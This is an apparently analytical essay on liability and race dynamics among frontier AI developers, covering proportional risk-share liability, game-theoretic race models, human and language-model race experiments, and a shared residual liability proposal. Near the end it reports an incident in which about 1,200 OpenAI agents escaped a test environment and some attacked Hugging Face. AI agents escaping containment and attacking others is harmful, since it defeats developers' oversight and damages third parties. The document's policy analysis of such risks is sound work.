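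Segerson's subsidies would solve this problem on average, but only if the government paid each developer $9 billion in every period without a catastrophe. Cooter and Porat reject subsidies because each firm gets credit for the whole group's improvement, so the firms could profit together from reducing harm even when doing so costs more than the harm it prevents.

The size of the bills also distorts the decision to enter or leave. If five factories each cause 100 of harm and each must pay for all 500, Cooter and Porat calculate that each would need a subsidy of 400 to have the right incentive to stay. They compare this to the US Superfund law, under which owners of contaminated land can owe enormous cleanup costs for waste they did not dump. If each factory instead pays only for the excess, and the excess is zero, it pays nothing for the 100 of harm it still causes, so too many factories stay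 open. This error is smaller, and a tax of 100 on each factory would correct it.

#### Collusion and mergers

When each of the three developers owes the whole loss, preventing $3 billion of expected harm saves them $9 billion in total. Together they would be willing to spend up to $9 billion on a measure worth only $3 billion. Cooter and Porat's rule removes this incentive to overspend if the developers owe nothing once they reach the target, because further spending would save them nothing. The incentive would remain if they owed $591 billion after any catastrophe.

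Cooter and Porat warn that two factories could also halve their combined liability by merging. That would be a serious drawback in an industry with only a few developers, because a merger would reduce what they owe without making any system safer.

#### Ruin

When developers have limited assets, a charge for the whole loss can amount to the fixed share it was supposed to replace. Suppose each developer can pay at most $200 billion, which is enough to cover A's share under the current-risk rule. Halving its risk then still saves A the full $3 billion under that rule. If A instead owes the whole loss, it pays $200 billion in a catastrophe whether or not it has halved its risk. Halving the risk only lowers the probability of that payment from 3 to 2.5 percent, which saves $1 billion, so the larger charge gives developers of this size a weaker incentive.

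If A has only $50 billion in assets, it saves $0.25 billion under either rule. Charging a developer for the whole loss gives it the full incentive only if it can pay $600 billion. Making it also pay for an insolvent rival would raise similar problems.

### An AI race with real players

All these calculations assume that a developer compares the cost of care with the reduction in its expected bill. Two studies from 2026, neither of which tests a liability rule, offer some evidence on how players behave when unsafe choices raise their own risk of losing everything.

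*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports an experiment in which pairs of people recruited online played companies competing for technological supremacy. Of the 471 people who signed up, 340 completed it. In each round, both players chose between Safe development, which moved them forward one step, and Unsafe development, which moved them one and a half. Choosing Unsafe also earned more tokens immediately, 2.4 rather than 1 against a Safe rival and 2 rather than 0.6 against an Unsafe one.

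The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 percent chance of ending after each round, so it lasted nine on average. The player who was ahead at the end won 100 tokens, worth £2, and tied players split the prize. The winner then risked a "setback" that wiped out everything it had earned in the race. The risk rose with how often the player had chosen Unsafe, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent depending on the group. Tied players also faced this risk, but losers did not.

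The payoffs imply the following average earnings, in tokens, for a player who makes the same choice in every round.

| Maximum risk | Safe against a Safe rival | Unsafe against a Safe rival | Safe against an Unsafe rival | Unsafe against an Unsafe rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **10%** | 59 | 109 | 5 | 61 |
| **60%** | 59 | 49 | 5 | 27 |
| **90%** | 59 | 12 | 5 | 7 |

At the two higher risk levels, always playing Safe is better than always playing Unsafe if the rival plays Safe, but worse if the rival plays Unsafe. An occasional Unsafe choice is more tempting. In a nine-round race against a rival that always plays Safe, a single Unsafe choice wins the whole prize by half a step, so the contest incentive is at its strongest. Even in the 90 percent group, that choice creates only a 10 percent risk of a setback, and it raises average earnings from 59 to 99 tokens.

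#### What the players did

About 56 percent of choices were Unsafe in both the group with a 60 percent maximum risk and the group with a 90 percent maximum risk. Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted in advance that people would choose Unsafe less often at 90 percent. People's willingness to gamble, measured in a separate task before the race, also did not predict their choices.

After seeing how the first players behaved, the researchers added the 10 percent group, which chose Unsafe 64 percent of the time. The difference from the other two groups is barely statistically significant, and it is not significant in regressions that adjust for the players' backgrounds. More than two-thirds of the added group's players were from South Africa, compared with less than a quarter of the 60 percent group's. At face value, a ninefold increase in the maximum risk reduced Unsafe choices by about eight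 percentage points.

The rival's behavior mattered more. The odds that a player chose Unsafe were more than twice as high if the rival had just done so. Fernández Domingos and Han did not plan this analysis in advance, and they caution that it does not establish cause and effect.

The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the title suggests. After both players chose Safe in a round, each step a player was behind raised their odds of choosing Unsafe by about a third. This result is significant in only one of the two most detailed regressions. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, those who were ahead were, if anything, more likely to choose it again.

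These results offer a little evidence about whether rivals would replace the risk that a careful developer removes. They would fully replace it only if they sped up when the developer slowed down. In the experiment, players were instead more likely to choose Safe after their rival had chosen Safe. But a real developer might not notice that a rival had slowed down, or might see the slowdown as a chance to win.

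#### Language models in the same race

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had language models play the same game against copies of themselves. The table shows how often five of the models chose Unsafe, alongside the human results. Each model's figure comes from only ten races.

| Player | 10% maximum risk | 60% maximum risk | 90% maximum risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite** | 100% | 80.1% | 69.9% |
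| **Gemini 3 Flash** | 100% | 72.3% | 53.9% |
| **Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite** | 83.8% | 70.8% | 62.6% |
| **People** | 64.0% | 55.8% | 56.4% |
| **GPT-5.4 nano** | 57.7% | 49.6% | 56.7% |
| **GPT-5 nano** | 12.3% | 15.1% | 14.5% |

The Gemini models became more careful as their own risk rose, while the two GPT models showed no clear trend. Claude Opus 5 changed the most, choosing Unsafe almost every time at the lowest risk level and almost never at the highest.

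Pham and colleagues also ran races with three to five players. GPT-5 nano chose Unsafe 20 percent of the time when it was leading or tied for the lead and 33 percent when it was last. But when the prompt described the company's executive as fond of risk, the leaders chose Unsafe more often than the players behind them. Pham and colleagues suspect that this is because players took the lead by choosing Unsafe. Position made little difference to GPT-5.4 nano's choices.

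The prompt's wording affected choices far more than position did. Changing the executive's described attitude from the most cautious to the most risk-seeking raised the share of Unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. A language model's choices in this game may therefore reflect its instructions more than how it would respond to a liability bill.

Some models may not understand the game. When Pham and colleagues tested a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, it recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time but calculated expected payoffs correctly only 17 percent of the time. They did not report the same test for the larger models, so it is unclear how many of those share this weakness.

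#### From players to companies

The human experiment suggests that making unsafe choices riskier for the person making them may not be enough to slow a race, but it does not show how large the effect would be for companies. The players had about 20 minutes and a few pounds at stake, while an AI company has lawyers, investors and a board, and could face bankruptcy. Each player also had only one rival and could see exactly how safely that rival had behaved.

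The game also leaves out the harm to others that liability is supposed to make developers consider. A setback hurts only the player who suffers it, so there are no damages to divide.

Losers in the game cannot suffer a setback, which is the biggest difference from a share rule. A player can choose Unsafe in most rounds, lose to a rival that chose it even more often, and keep all its round-by-round earnings. A player who is behind therefore risks a setback only if it succeeds in catching up. Under proportional risk-share liability, a developer that trails its rivals still owes its share of the damages, even if the leader's system causes the catastrophe. Fernández Domingos and Han list liability among the mechanisms that future experiments should test, and an obvious first test would be to charge losers for their risk.

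## Two models of a race in which developers answer for the risk

In the race experiment, only the winner could suffer a setback. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models a race in which a catastrophe at any developer ruins all of them, so a developer that falls behind still has something to lose. Developers go too fast in this model because they ignore the harm they may do to others and because they want to beat each other to a prize. A Pigouvian charge on risk would remove only the first reason.

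### Three developers and one prize

Three identical developers go through a "takeoff period" that begins when AI can do the work of machine learning engineers and ends when it outperforms human scientists in every field. Each developer decides at the start how much of its computing power to devote to capability research. It always devotes 5 percent to safety research and uses the rest to serve customers. Developers that devote 50 percent to capability research finish the takeoff period in 18 months.

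Slower development gives safety research more time, and a year of that research reduces the danger at every later stage by almost two-thirds. But a slower developer also spends more months running models that are already dangerous. In the main scenario, the benefit of the extra research is larger than the added danger, so delay reduces risk.

Gan measures danger as a hazard, the monthly rate at which a catastrophe occurs if none has occurred yet. Hazards, unlike probabilities, can be added over time, so a hazard of 1 percent a month for a year gives a cumulative hazard of 12 percent and a probability of about 11 percent. In the full-speed race, the cumulative hazard is 139 percent and the probability of catastrophe is 75 percent. Three-quarters of the hazard falls in roughly the last three months, when the models are most capable.

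A catastrophe at any developer wipes out all three businesses. If there is no catastrophe, each developer keeps its business and one of them also wins a prize. The prize represents commercial leadership and makes up half of the industry's total value. A developer that is a year ahead of two evenly matched rivals wins the prize 55 percent of the time.

### What a month's delay has to achieve

A developer that finishes a month earlier gains 0.25 percent of its stake because it gets its money sooner. Its chance of winning the prize also rises by about 1.7 percentage points, which adds another 2.5 percent. It will therefore accept a month's delay only if the extra safety is worth at least 2.75 percent of its stake.

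Gan expresses this threshold as the fall in cumulative hazard if all three developers took the extra month. If one developer takes the month alone, hazard falls by only a third as much, so the threshold is three times 2.75 percent, or 8.25 percent. But the delay also protects its two rivals' stakes, and if the developer counted those too, the benefit would triple and the threshold would fall to 2.75 percent.

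When all three move at the same pace, none gains on the others, so a month's delay costs only the 0.25 percent lost by getting the money later. The table compares four versions of the race.

| | Hazard reduction needed for a month's delay | Computing power spent on capability research | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Racing** | 8.25% | 50% | 75% |
| **Each developer counts all the hazard it adds** | 2.75% | 3.1% | 33% |
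| **No contest, but each counts only its own losses** | 0.75% | 0.33% | 12% |
| **Common pace** | 0.25% | 0.06% | 6% |

The second row is the closest to a Pigouvian charge. Making each developer count its rivals' losses removes 42 of the 69 percentage points that separate racing from a common pace. The contest incentive accounts for the other 27.

The contest looks much more important if it is removed first, since that alone lowers the probability from 75 to 12 percent. The two problems multiply each other because a developer that ignores two-thirds of the harm it causes will accept three times as much hazard for any private gain, including a better chance at the prize. The contest explains about 65 percent of the gap when averaged over both orders of removal.

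The research shares at the slower speeds look extreme because computing power doubles every six months in the model. Cutting the research share from 50 to 25 percent delays the finish only from 18 months to 22. At the common pace, the takeoff period lasts 69 months. If the developers could agree to a delay of at most one year, the probability of catastrophe would fall only to 47 percent.

Developers respond to more safety research by speeding up, which offsets part of its benefit. If all three raise the share of computing power they use for safety research from 5 to 25 percent, they also raise the share for capability research from 50 to 75 percent, and the probability of catastrophe falls only to 54 percent. Gan applies this result to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026. The accord commits them to safety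 audits but does not limit their speed.

### When one developer slows down alone

If one developer alone adopts the common pace, its rivals cut their research share from 50 to 35 percent, and the probability of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 percent. That is about a quarter of the reduction that would result if all developers adopted it. Most of the reduction comes from the careful developer's own restraint, since the probability would have fallen to 61 percent even if its rivals had not reacted.

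If one of three developers slows down slightly, its rivals' response depends on the size of the prize. They slow down too if the prize is worth more than three times each developer's basic business, and speed up if it is worth less. In the main scenario it is worth exactly three times as much, so the rivals keep their speed and do not replace any of the risk that the careful developer removes.

Gan does not model liability payments, but the share rule can be applied to his figures. Suppose a catastrophe costs outsiders $600 billion and a court divides the damages according to each developer's share of cumulative hazard. While all three developers race, each has an expected bill of $150 billion. If one slows down alone, it would create only about 2 percent of the remaining hazard, and its expected bill would fall to $8 billion. It would save $142 billion, although expected harm would fall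 by only $108 billion, including the effect of its rivals' slowdown. If its share were fixed at one third, it would save $36 billion.

The developer would also finish about four years after its rivals, and its chance of winning the prize would fall from one in three to about 1 percent.

### Losses outside the industry

This model includes only the developers' own losses. In most catastrophes, the harm to everyone else would be far larger. The calculations below, which are not Gan's, add that harm.

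We assume that in a catastrophe outsiders lose nine times what the three developers' stakes are worth, however fast the developers go, and that outsiders gain nothing if AI arrives sooner. Each developer pays in advance for all the expected harm it adds to rivals and outsiders, because after a catastrophe it would have nothing left to pay with.

A given reduction in hazard is now worth ten times as much, so developers accept a month's delay for a tenth of the reduction they needed before. The racing threshold drops from 2.75 to 0.275 percent, and the threshold for a common pace that also takes account of outsiders drops from 0.25 to 0.025 percent. The racing threshold is 11 times the common one both before and after the change. Charging for outside losses makes hazard more expensive for developers but leaves the gain from beating a rival unchanged.

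The racing developers' threshold of 0.275 percent is 11 times too high, but this does not make the risk 11 times too high. Their threshold is close to the 0.25 percent at which the probability of catastrophe was about 6 percent. If they respond to the charge as they respond to their own losses, they would slow to roughly that point. Slowing further would reduce cumulative hazard by less than 0.3 percentage points for each extra month. A full charge for large outside losses could therefore achieve most of the reduction in risk even though the race continues, if developers could pay it.

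### How far an overcharge offsets the contest

When the danger is this high, proportional risk-share liability would charge a developer for more than the harm it adds. Assume again that the court divides outside losses by shares of cumulative hazard, so each developer pays a third. A cumulative hazard of 139 percent means a 75 percent probability of catastrophe, so the court charges developers for an average of 0.54 points of probability per percentage point of hazard. One more point of hazard would add only 0.25 points, because three times out of four the catastrophe would happen anyway.

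By the formula for how the bill moves, a developer pays a third of the marginal figure plus two-thirds of the average, or 0.44. That is about 1.8 times the harm it adds. (If the court instead compared each developer's separate probability of causing a catastrophe, which is 37 percent, the figure would be about 1.5.)

When outside losses are much larger than the developers' stakes, a charge would have to be about 11 times marginal harm to cancel the contest incentive. A charge of 1.8 times marginal harm reduces the ratio between the racing and common thresholds from 11 to about 6. Under the share rule, the charge falls relative to marginal harm as developers slow down, from 1.15 times marginal harm when the probability of catastrophe is 33 percent to 1.02 times when it is 6 percent. The rule therefore offsets the contest incentive most when the race is most dangerous, but it can't hold developers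 at the common pace.

A court could multiply the damages by 11, but damages that large could deter worthwhile work. A charge on a developer's head start could be much smaller. In the main scenario, a charge of 2.5 percent of the developer's stake for each month it finishes earlier would cancel what it gains from its rivals' losses.

### How much rests on the 75 percent

Gan calls his numbers a scenario, not an estimate. He takes the 75 percent probability and the 18-month race from a worked example in AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*. He also assumes that racing developers spend half their computing power on capability research, and makes the contest strong enough to explain that choice. The contest will therefore look important whenever the danger alone should have slowed the developers down.

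With a 25 percent probability of catastrophe, developers have less reason to slow down, so a weaker contest can explain the same speed. A common pace would lower the probability to about 4 percent. Making each developer count all the hazard it adds would achieve 80 percent of that reduction, lowering the probability to about 8 percent. The racing threshold would then be about 2.3 times the common one, instead of 11 times.

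Surveys of AI researchers give median probabilities of catastrophe of 5 to 10 percent, although these are not forecasts for a full-speed race. If the probability is below about 12 percent, no strength of contest is consistent with the assumed speed, because developers would spend more than half their computing power on research even without a prize.

The model also requires each developer to choose one research share and keep it for the whole race, but real developers could watch their rivals and change course. If developers learned nothing from safety research over time, delay would only prolong the danger, so even a common pace would not be slow.

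### Deploying first because ruin is shared

In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2026, first released in December 2025), Tan models the end of a race, when two rivals are ready to deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do all human cognitive work. The first to deploy takes most or all of the gains if the system is safe, but both suffer the same catastrophic loss if it isn't.

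Suppose that deployment costs 10, that the system has an 80 percent chance of being safe, and that each rival would lose 100 if ruin occurred. The first to deploy gets the full value of a safe system. The table shows a rival's expected payoff from deploying first and from letting the other deploy first, for three possible values of a safe system.

| Value of a safe system | Deploy first | Let the other deploy | Both rivals together |
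|---|---|---|---|
| **30** | −6 | −20 | −26 |
| **50** | 10 | −20 | −10 |
| **70** | 26 | −20 | 6 |

If nobody deployed, both would get zero. At a value of 30, even the winner expects a loss, but it deploys because it would lose more by waiting. Tan calls the range of values where this happens the "suicide region". Here it runs from 12.5, where deploying first becomes better than waiting, to 37.5, where the first to deploy breaks even. The two rivals together break even only at 62.5.

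Making ruin worse does not stop the rivals from racing. If each rival lost 1,000 in ruin instead of 100, its expected loss would rise by 180 whether it went first or second, so the difference between the two choices would stay the same. The change would only widen the suicide region, because a developer would need a more valuable system to break even. Tan contrasts this with nuclear deterrence, in which a country that holds its fire can expect to survive.

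The argument depends on how a rival responds when a developer waits. If waiting persuaded the rival to wait too, a developer facing the first row of the table would compare −6 with zero and hold back. Tan assumes instead that the race is already under way and that the rival will deploy an equally dangerous system.

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) reach a related conclusion with a different model in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*. In their model, firms race when the market is above a critical size, even though achieving AGI has negative expected value.

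A developer that thinks it is safer than its rival has even more reason to hurry. Suppose it believes its own system has an 80 percent chance of being safe and its rival's has a 70 percent chance. It then believes going first would avoid 10 of expected ruin, which in this example covers the whole cost of deployment. It would therefore deploy a system of any positive value, and a worse catastrophe would make it more eager to do so.

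### Why the charge has to be twice the loss

Tan proposes a charge that falls only on the rival that deploys first. To make that rival wait until deployment is good for the two rivals combined, the charge must be at least 2*D*, where *D* is the loss each suffers from ruin. In the example, the charge must be at least 200, on top of the developer's own loss of 100.

An ordinary Pigouvian charge would be 100, the harm to the other rival, because the developer already bears its own loss. But that loss doesn't deter it here, because it expects the same loss if it waits. The charge therefore has to make up for the missing deterrent too. With a charge of 100, a developer would still go first at a value of 50, because it expects −10 from deploying and −20 from waiting. With a charge of 200, it expects −30 from deploying, so it waits.

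The doubling depends on Tan's charge going to a regulator or a fund. If the developer instead paid its rival 100 in compensation, it would lose 200 in a catastrophe and the rival would lose nothing. The difference between their losses would still be 200, with half the charge. Full compensation for the rival's loss would therefore be enough, although nobody could collect it after a catastrophe that destroyed the courts.

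Charging the rivals equal shares would not make them more careful. Suppose damages of 200 go to a public fund and a court charges each rival 100, whoever deployed. The charge then cancels out of the choice between going first and waiting, just as the ruin does, and the first rival still deploys at any value above 12.5. A charge discourages going first only to the extent that a developer pays more for going first than for waiting.

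Under proportional risk-share liability, a rival that has not deployed might have created no risk and so owe nothing. The first to deploy would then pay the full 200, exactly enough to make it wait. But the rival may also have dangerous systems, in older products or inside the company. If the first to deploy creates three-quarters of the risk, it pays 150 and its rival pays 50. The difference of 100 is only half of what is needed to make it wait. If a court cannot tell whose system caused the catastrophe and assumes equal risk, liability would have no effect on the race to deploy.

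These figures still leave out everyone except the two rivals. If outsiders would lose another 800, the charge would have to be 1,000.

Tan admits that no company or country could set aside twice the cost of global ruin, and expects liability to work best for disasters that people survive. A smaller charge still helps. In the example, a charge of 50 raises the value at which the first rival deploys from 12.5 to 25.

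Developers would post the money before deployment, through an escrow account or a catastrophe bond, to make sure it is available. A developer would forfeit it by deploying without an independent safety certificate, even if no harm followed. This solves the problem of collecting damages after a catastrophe, but it works more like a fine for breaking a rule. A developer would respond to the certifier's demands, which might not match the risk.

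*A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (Kapelko, 2026) adds a voluntary fee to Tan's model. An intermediary would help developers share computing power and data, and charge them for the expected harm each deal added by speeding them up. The fees would fund safety research. Developers would join if the deals were worth more to them than the fees. But the fee would not apply to any speed they gained on their own, which would leave much of the race uncharged. Kapelko also warns that the plan would backfire if too much of the research made models more capable instead of safer.

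### Sharing the prize instead

The other way to make waiting more attractive is to give the second rival part of the prize. In the example, the second rival would need 40 percent of the gains from a safe system. Each rival would then break even at a value of 62.5, and neither would want to go first at any lower value. The necessary share approaches half as the possible ruin gets larger, and is 49 percent if each rival would lose 1,000 from ruin.

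Tan suggests sharing the prize through a windfall clause, an agreement to redistribute extraordinary profits from AI. The winner would pay only if its system was safe and profitable, when it could afford to. Liability payments come due after a failure, when the developer may be bankrupt. But prize-sharing gives victims nothing, and it can make developers too reluctant to deploy. If the rivals split the gains equally, each would prefer to let the other pay the cost of deployment, however valuable the system was. Tan accepts some excess delay as a safety margin because waiting loses only limited benefits, while a catastrophe could do unlimited harm.

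Reducing the prize without eliminating it would help in Gan's model too. If the prize made up a quarter of the industry's value instead of half, the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 49 percent. This would help less than making each developer count all the hazard it adds, but it doesn't require estimating any developer's risk.

Gan also considers what would happen if every developer published its research findings immediately. Nobody could get ahead, so there would be no race. Each developer's research would also move the whole industry forward, so the effect on that developer's own stake would reflect both the full benefit of speed and the full danger. The developers would slow to the common pace without any charge. In practice, they would publish late and keep some findings to themselves, and foreign rivals could read whatever they published.

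### When developers pause without any charge

Developers may have more options than deploying first or letting a rival deploy first. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that can speed up, slow down or pause at any time, and each can see what the other is doing. Safety knowledge advances at a steady rate, slower than the firms' top speed. When the more capable firm gets ahead of safety knowledge, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits forever.

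A firm's profits grow with its own capability and shrink with its rival's. Suppose each unit of its own capability adds 2 to its growth rate, each unit of its rival's subtracts 1, and safety advances at half of top speed. If both firms slow from top speed to the pace of safety, each gives up half of (2 − 1), or 0.5. If one firm slows while its rival keeps racing, it gives up half of 2, or 1. The difference of 0.5, which comes entirely from falling behind the rival, is the contest incentive.

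The firms' behavior depends on the "effective hazard", the constant rate of disaster that would make racing as valuable as it is under the actual, changing risk.

| Effective hazard | What the firms can sustain |
|---|---|
| **Below 0.5** | Only racing |
| **0.5 to 1** | Either racing or moving at the pace of safety |
| **Above 1** | Moving at the pace of safety, but not racing whatever happens |

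In the middle range, both firms would be better off at the safe pace, but neither can get there by slowing down alone. Above 1, a firm that is ahead gains by slowing for a while even if its rival never does. All of this assumes that the firms start close to the level safety research can handle. If they are already far beyond it, they lose too much by waiting for safety to catch up, so they race anyway.

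Greater danger can stop a race in this model because a firm that is ahead can delay the disaster by pausing, and its rival may pause in return. It cannot stop a race in Tan's model, where waiting only affects who deploys.

The firms in this model pay no damages. Fudenberg and Koh note that firms would find it easier to slow down together if they also bore some of society's losses. A charge could therefore make restraint possible where firms could otherwise only race. They might still race, because each would have to expect the other to slow down.

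When the firms are level, the danger depends on whichever one keeps racing, so a firm that pauses alone does not reduce it. As with the filters, charging each firm a share of the current risk could still reward the first to pause, but charging each for the marginal harm it causes would not.

Firms can sustain the safe pace by threatening to race forever if either one exceeds it. That threat is weaker if a firm can hide its progress. Suppose outsiders see a new model only six months after the firm has built it, and safety advances at half of top speed. A firm that secretly races gains a lead equal to three months of full-speed work before its rival finds out. A long enough delay makes cheating worthwhile when the danger is moderate, but if the danger is high enough, the firms can keep to the safe pace however long the delay. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside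 the companies, such as Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR), could shorten the delay.

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies a related model in which stopping is permanent, which makes hidden progress more dangerous. If each firm learns too slowly that the other has stopped, both may race until disaster is certain. Even with better information, each firm needs to trust that the other is rational. If trust is low, they always race to disaster; if it is intermediate, they may stop at once or never stop; and if it is high, two rational firms are very unlikely to race forever.

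## A proposal to make rivals cover the damages a failed developer cannot pay

A developer that cannot pay for a catastrophe has too little reason to prevent one. Friedman (2025), in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, proposes that if a frontier developer causes a catastrophe and cannot pay all the damages, all the other frontier developers should have to cover the rest.

Friedman's rule solves a different problem from proportional risk-share liability. It applies only after a court finds a developer liable, so if nobody can tell whose system did the damage, there is no shortfall to share. Friedman accepts that the rule has little effect if courts rarely hold anyone liable. But it does use risk shares to divide the shortfall, so a less dangerous developer pays less when a rival cannot cover its damages.

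When an American insurance company fails, a state guaranty fund makes the surviving insurers pay its policyholders' claims. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures bank deposits, charges banks according to a formula that combines financial and risk measures. Friedman's proposal would make rivals pay when an AI developer fails, as the guaranty funds do, and divide the bill by a formula, as the FDIC does. He suggests basing the formula on computing power, parameter count (the number of weights in a model) and revenue from AI products.

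Friedman expects the proposal to make the industry pay for more of the harm it causes and to give each developer a reason to watch and restrain the others, which could slow the race.

### What a developer saves by halving its risk

Suppose each of the three developers in the running example can pay up to $300 billion of the $600 billion loss. If developer A's system causes the catastrophe, A pays $300 billion and the other two cover the remaining $300 billion. If a rival's system causes it, A and the third developer each pay $150 billion of the shortfall. A therefore has a 1 percent chance of owing $300 billion and a 2 percent chance of owing $150 billion, so its expected bill is $3 billion + $3 billion = $6 billion.

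If A halves its risk, its chance of owing $300 billion falls to 0.5 percent, which saves $1.5 billion. The saving on the other half of its bill, which covers rivals' shortfalls, depends on the formula. If the formula follows risk, A's weight is now half that of the other surviving developer, so A pays a third of a rival's shortfall, or $100 billion. A 2 percent chance of owing that amount costs $2 billion, which is $1 billion less than before. If the formula still weights the developers equally, A saves nothing on that half.

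| | A's own catastrophes | Rivals' catastrophes | Total bill | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Before A halves its risk** | $3 billion | $3 billion | $6 billion | |
| **After, formula follows risk** | $1.5 billion | $2 billion | $3.5 billion | $2.5 billion |
| **After, formula does not follow risk** | $1.5 billion | $3 billion | $4.5 billion | $1.5 billion |

Expected harm falls by $3 billion in either case. Under ordinary liability, A would pay up to $300 billion for its own catastrophes and nothing for other developers'. Its expected bill would fall from $3 billion to $1.5 billion, so it would also save $1.5 billion. Friedman's rule therefore improves A's incentive to take care only if the formula accounts for A's improved safety.

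Even with a perfect formula, A saves $0.5 billion less than the full $3 billion, because its share of a rival's shortfall falls only from a half to a third. Its share would have to fall to a quarter for A to save the full amount. The formula does better on the size of the bill, since A owes the $6 billion of expected harm it adds before it takes more care.

This works only if the developers together have enough money to cover the damages. If each has only $50 billion, any catastrophe bankrupts all three, so A saves no more by halving its risk than it would under ordinary liability, although the victims collect $150 billion instead of $50 billion. Friedman's examples of large losses are Hurricane Katrina, at about $125 billion, and the coronavirus pandemic, which cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion. A rich developer might be able to cover a loss the size of Katrina by itself,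 while one the size of the pandemic would probably bankrupt the whole industry. His rule changes incentives most for losses between those extremes.

### Whether the formula would notice

Computing power, parameter count and revenue measure size, so a developer that only tested or protected its models better would be in the bottom row of the table. It could do even worse if the formula counted only computing power. If A halved its risk with monitoring that used 20 percent more computing power, as OpenAI's reportedly does, its share of a rival's shortfall would rise from 50 to about 55 percent. Halving its risk would then save A about $1.2 billion, less than under ordinary liability.

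Friedman points out that a regulation with a fixed parameter threshold could become outdated as smaller models become dangerous. A parameter count in his formula could become outdated for the same reason.

The suggested measures would respond better to a developer that slowed down by training fewer or smaller models, because it would use less computing power. Its revenue, like past sales, would take longer to reflect the change. A developer that eliminated its risk but kept an equal share under the formula would still owe $3 billion for its rivals' catastrophes.

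The insurance precedent offers little help in setting charges by risk. According to the National Conference of Insurance Guaranty Funds (NCIGF), assessments depend on the premiums an insurer has written, a measure of its size. Scott Harrington, writing about government guarantees for insurance, thought accurate risk-based premiums were probably infeasible. A formula for AI catastrophes would be even harder to check, because none have occurred to compare it with.

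Alternatively, Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, proposes surveying experts, including the developers, and rewarding honest answers with a scoring method called the Bayesian Truth Serum. Under Friedman's rule, however, every developer would gain from making its rivals look more dangerous, because that would reduce its own share of any shortfall.

### Moral hazard

Moral hazard is the tendency to take more risk when someone else bears part of the cost. If A's rivals will pay for half the damage from a catastrophe A causes, A might seem to have less reason to prevent it.

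Friedman replies that ordinary liability already has this problem, since a bankrupt developer leaves its victims to bear the damages it cannot pay. The calculation supports him, since A loses $300 billion in its own catastrophe under either rule. The three developers' bills add up to $18 billion under his rule, which is all of the expected harm, but only $9 billion under ordinary liability. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) uses a similar argument to defend a legal cap on liability for AI developers.

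This defense depends on what triggers the rivals' payments. In Friedman's simplest version, the developer responsible for the damage pays everything it can before its rivals pay anything. But he worries about letting a developer fail if it is close to a breakthrough in safety, or if a less scrupulous company or a foreign competitor might buy its assets. He therefore considers other triggers, including a fixed sum, a percentage of what the developer can pay, and a decision by an official.

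Suppose A's rivals start paying once A has paid $150 billion, half of what it can afford. If the formula follows risk, A saves $2.25 billion by halving its risk, only slightly less than before. If the formula does not follow risk, A saves $0.75 billion, half of what it would save under ordinary liability. Friedman's reply that a good formula can limit moral hazard is therefore correct, but an early trigger makes a bad formula much more harmful.

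He also suggests treating the rivals' payments as loans to the responsible developer. If A eventually repaid the $150 billion it had been allowed to keep, the early trigger would weaken its incentive only by letting it pay later. Repayment would do nothing under the original trigger, since A would have no money left.

Economists have long worried that the guaranty funds Friedman takes as a model create moral hazard. NBER's *State Guaranty Funds Encourage Insurers to Take Excessive Risks*, which summarizes work by James Bohn and Brian Hall, warns that nearly insolvent insurers may be especially reckless because they have little to lose. Harrington adds that guarantees give customers less reason to choose a safe insurer. This second effect should be weaker for AI, since most victims of a catastrophe would never have chosen the developer.

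### What a developer gains from a careful rival

Friedman replies that moral hazard could be useful, because developers who think their rivals have become more reckless have more reason to restrain them.

They do have a small reason. If B halves its risk, A is less likely to have to pay for B's catastrophe, which saves A $0.75 billion. But B also pays a smaller share when C fails, which costs A another $0.5 billion. A's net gain is only $0.25 billion, although expected harm has fallen by $3 billion. If the formula did not base shares on risk, A would gain the full $0.75 billion.

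When B keeps more of the saving from its own care, less is left for A and C. The formula therefore cannot give developers strong incentives both to be careful themselves and to restrain each other.

Small gains can still make a deal worthwhile. Suppose B can halve its risk for $2.8 billion. The reduction is worth making, but it would lower B's bill by only $2.5 billion. If A and C each pay B $0.2 billion, all three come out ahead. Under ordinary liability, B would save $1.5 billion and its rivals would save nothing, so they would have no reason to pay B.

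Friedman also expects developers to share alignment tools, which help keep AI systems doing what their developers intend. Suppose A invents a tool that would halve the risk of any developer's system. A saves $2.5 billion by using the tool alone and $3 billion if its rivals use it too, so it would give the tool away only if the lost competitive advantage cost it less than $0.5 billion. Ordinary liability would give A no reason to share the tool.

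### What a developer could see

A developer can restrain a rival only if it knows what the rival is doing. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) find in *Catastrophic Liability* that many AI laboratories disclose too little about their safety measures, testing and governance for outsiders to verify their safety claims. Friedman's rule would give developers a reason to monitor their rivals without giving them the right to inspect anything.

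A developer can test a rival's released models like any other customer, but the most dangerous systems may be unreleased. In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents escaped a test environment, and hundreds of them attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Roughly 95 percent of the agents ran on an internal research model, according to Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*, so no rival could have tested it beforehand.

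Independent evaluators could do the monitoring instead. Holland & Knight describes a proposal by Amodei to give organizations such as METR ongoing, employee-like access to developers' systems and training. Anthropic has committed to this on its own. The arrangement resembles bank supervision, in which officials work inside large banks, and it requires no agreement between competitors.

Insurers also relied mainly on specialists to identify troubled companies, even though surviving insurers had to pay for failures. The Cato Institute's *Should Feds Regulate Insurance Company Solvency* described in 1991 how examiners working for the state regulators' national association used financial ratios to do this.

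### What competitors may agree to

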